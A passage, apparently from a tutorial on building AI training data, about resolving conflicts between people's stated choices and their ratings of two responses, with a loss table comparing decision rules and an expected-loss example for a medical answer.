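People's replies may also depend on how she asks, so she should vary which of their earlier responses she shows them first. Their explanations can help even when they don't resolve the conflict. For example, if several people say they rated B higher for accuracy but picked A because it was shorter, she knows what to test next. But if people stand by both responses, as Lichtenstein's student did, she has used their time and still has no ranking.

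### What a mistake costs

Suppose each user values the better answer g more than the other. The table shows what users lose on average under each rule.

| Rule | Answer the system favours | Loss if A is better | Loss if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey choice | A | 0 | g |
| Pool at equal noise, 100 pairs of ratings | B | g | 0 |
| Pool at equal noise, 10 pairs of ratings | A | 0 | g |
| Keep only agreed rankings | Either, at random | g/2 | g/2 |
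| Fit the job: choosing between drafts | A | 0 | g |
| Fit the job: discarding poor answers | B | g | 0 |
| Ask | The one people settle on | Cost of asking, plus g if they settle on B | Cost of asking, plus g if they settle on A |

The developer can use different rules for different conflicts. She could first test whether random error could explain the conflict, because if it could, pooling the two signals makes the best use of the data. If random error can't explain it, more data of the same kind won't help. If the same people gave both kinds of feedback and the stakes justify asking them about the conflict, she should do so. Otherwise she has reason to keep both possibilities open, unless she can show that one signal better predicts success at the job.

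She should also consider whether one mistake would be worse than the other. Suppose A is a friendlier answer to a medical question, and some raters marked it down because they thought it left out a warning. If the raters are wrong, each user loses 1 unit of satisfaction when she chooses B. If they are right, each user loses 10 units when she chooses A. She should train the system to prefer B unless she is more than 91% sure that A is better.
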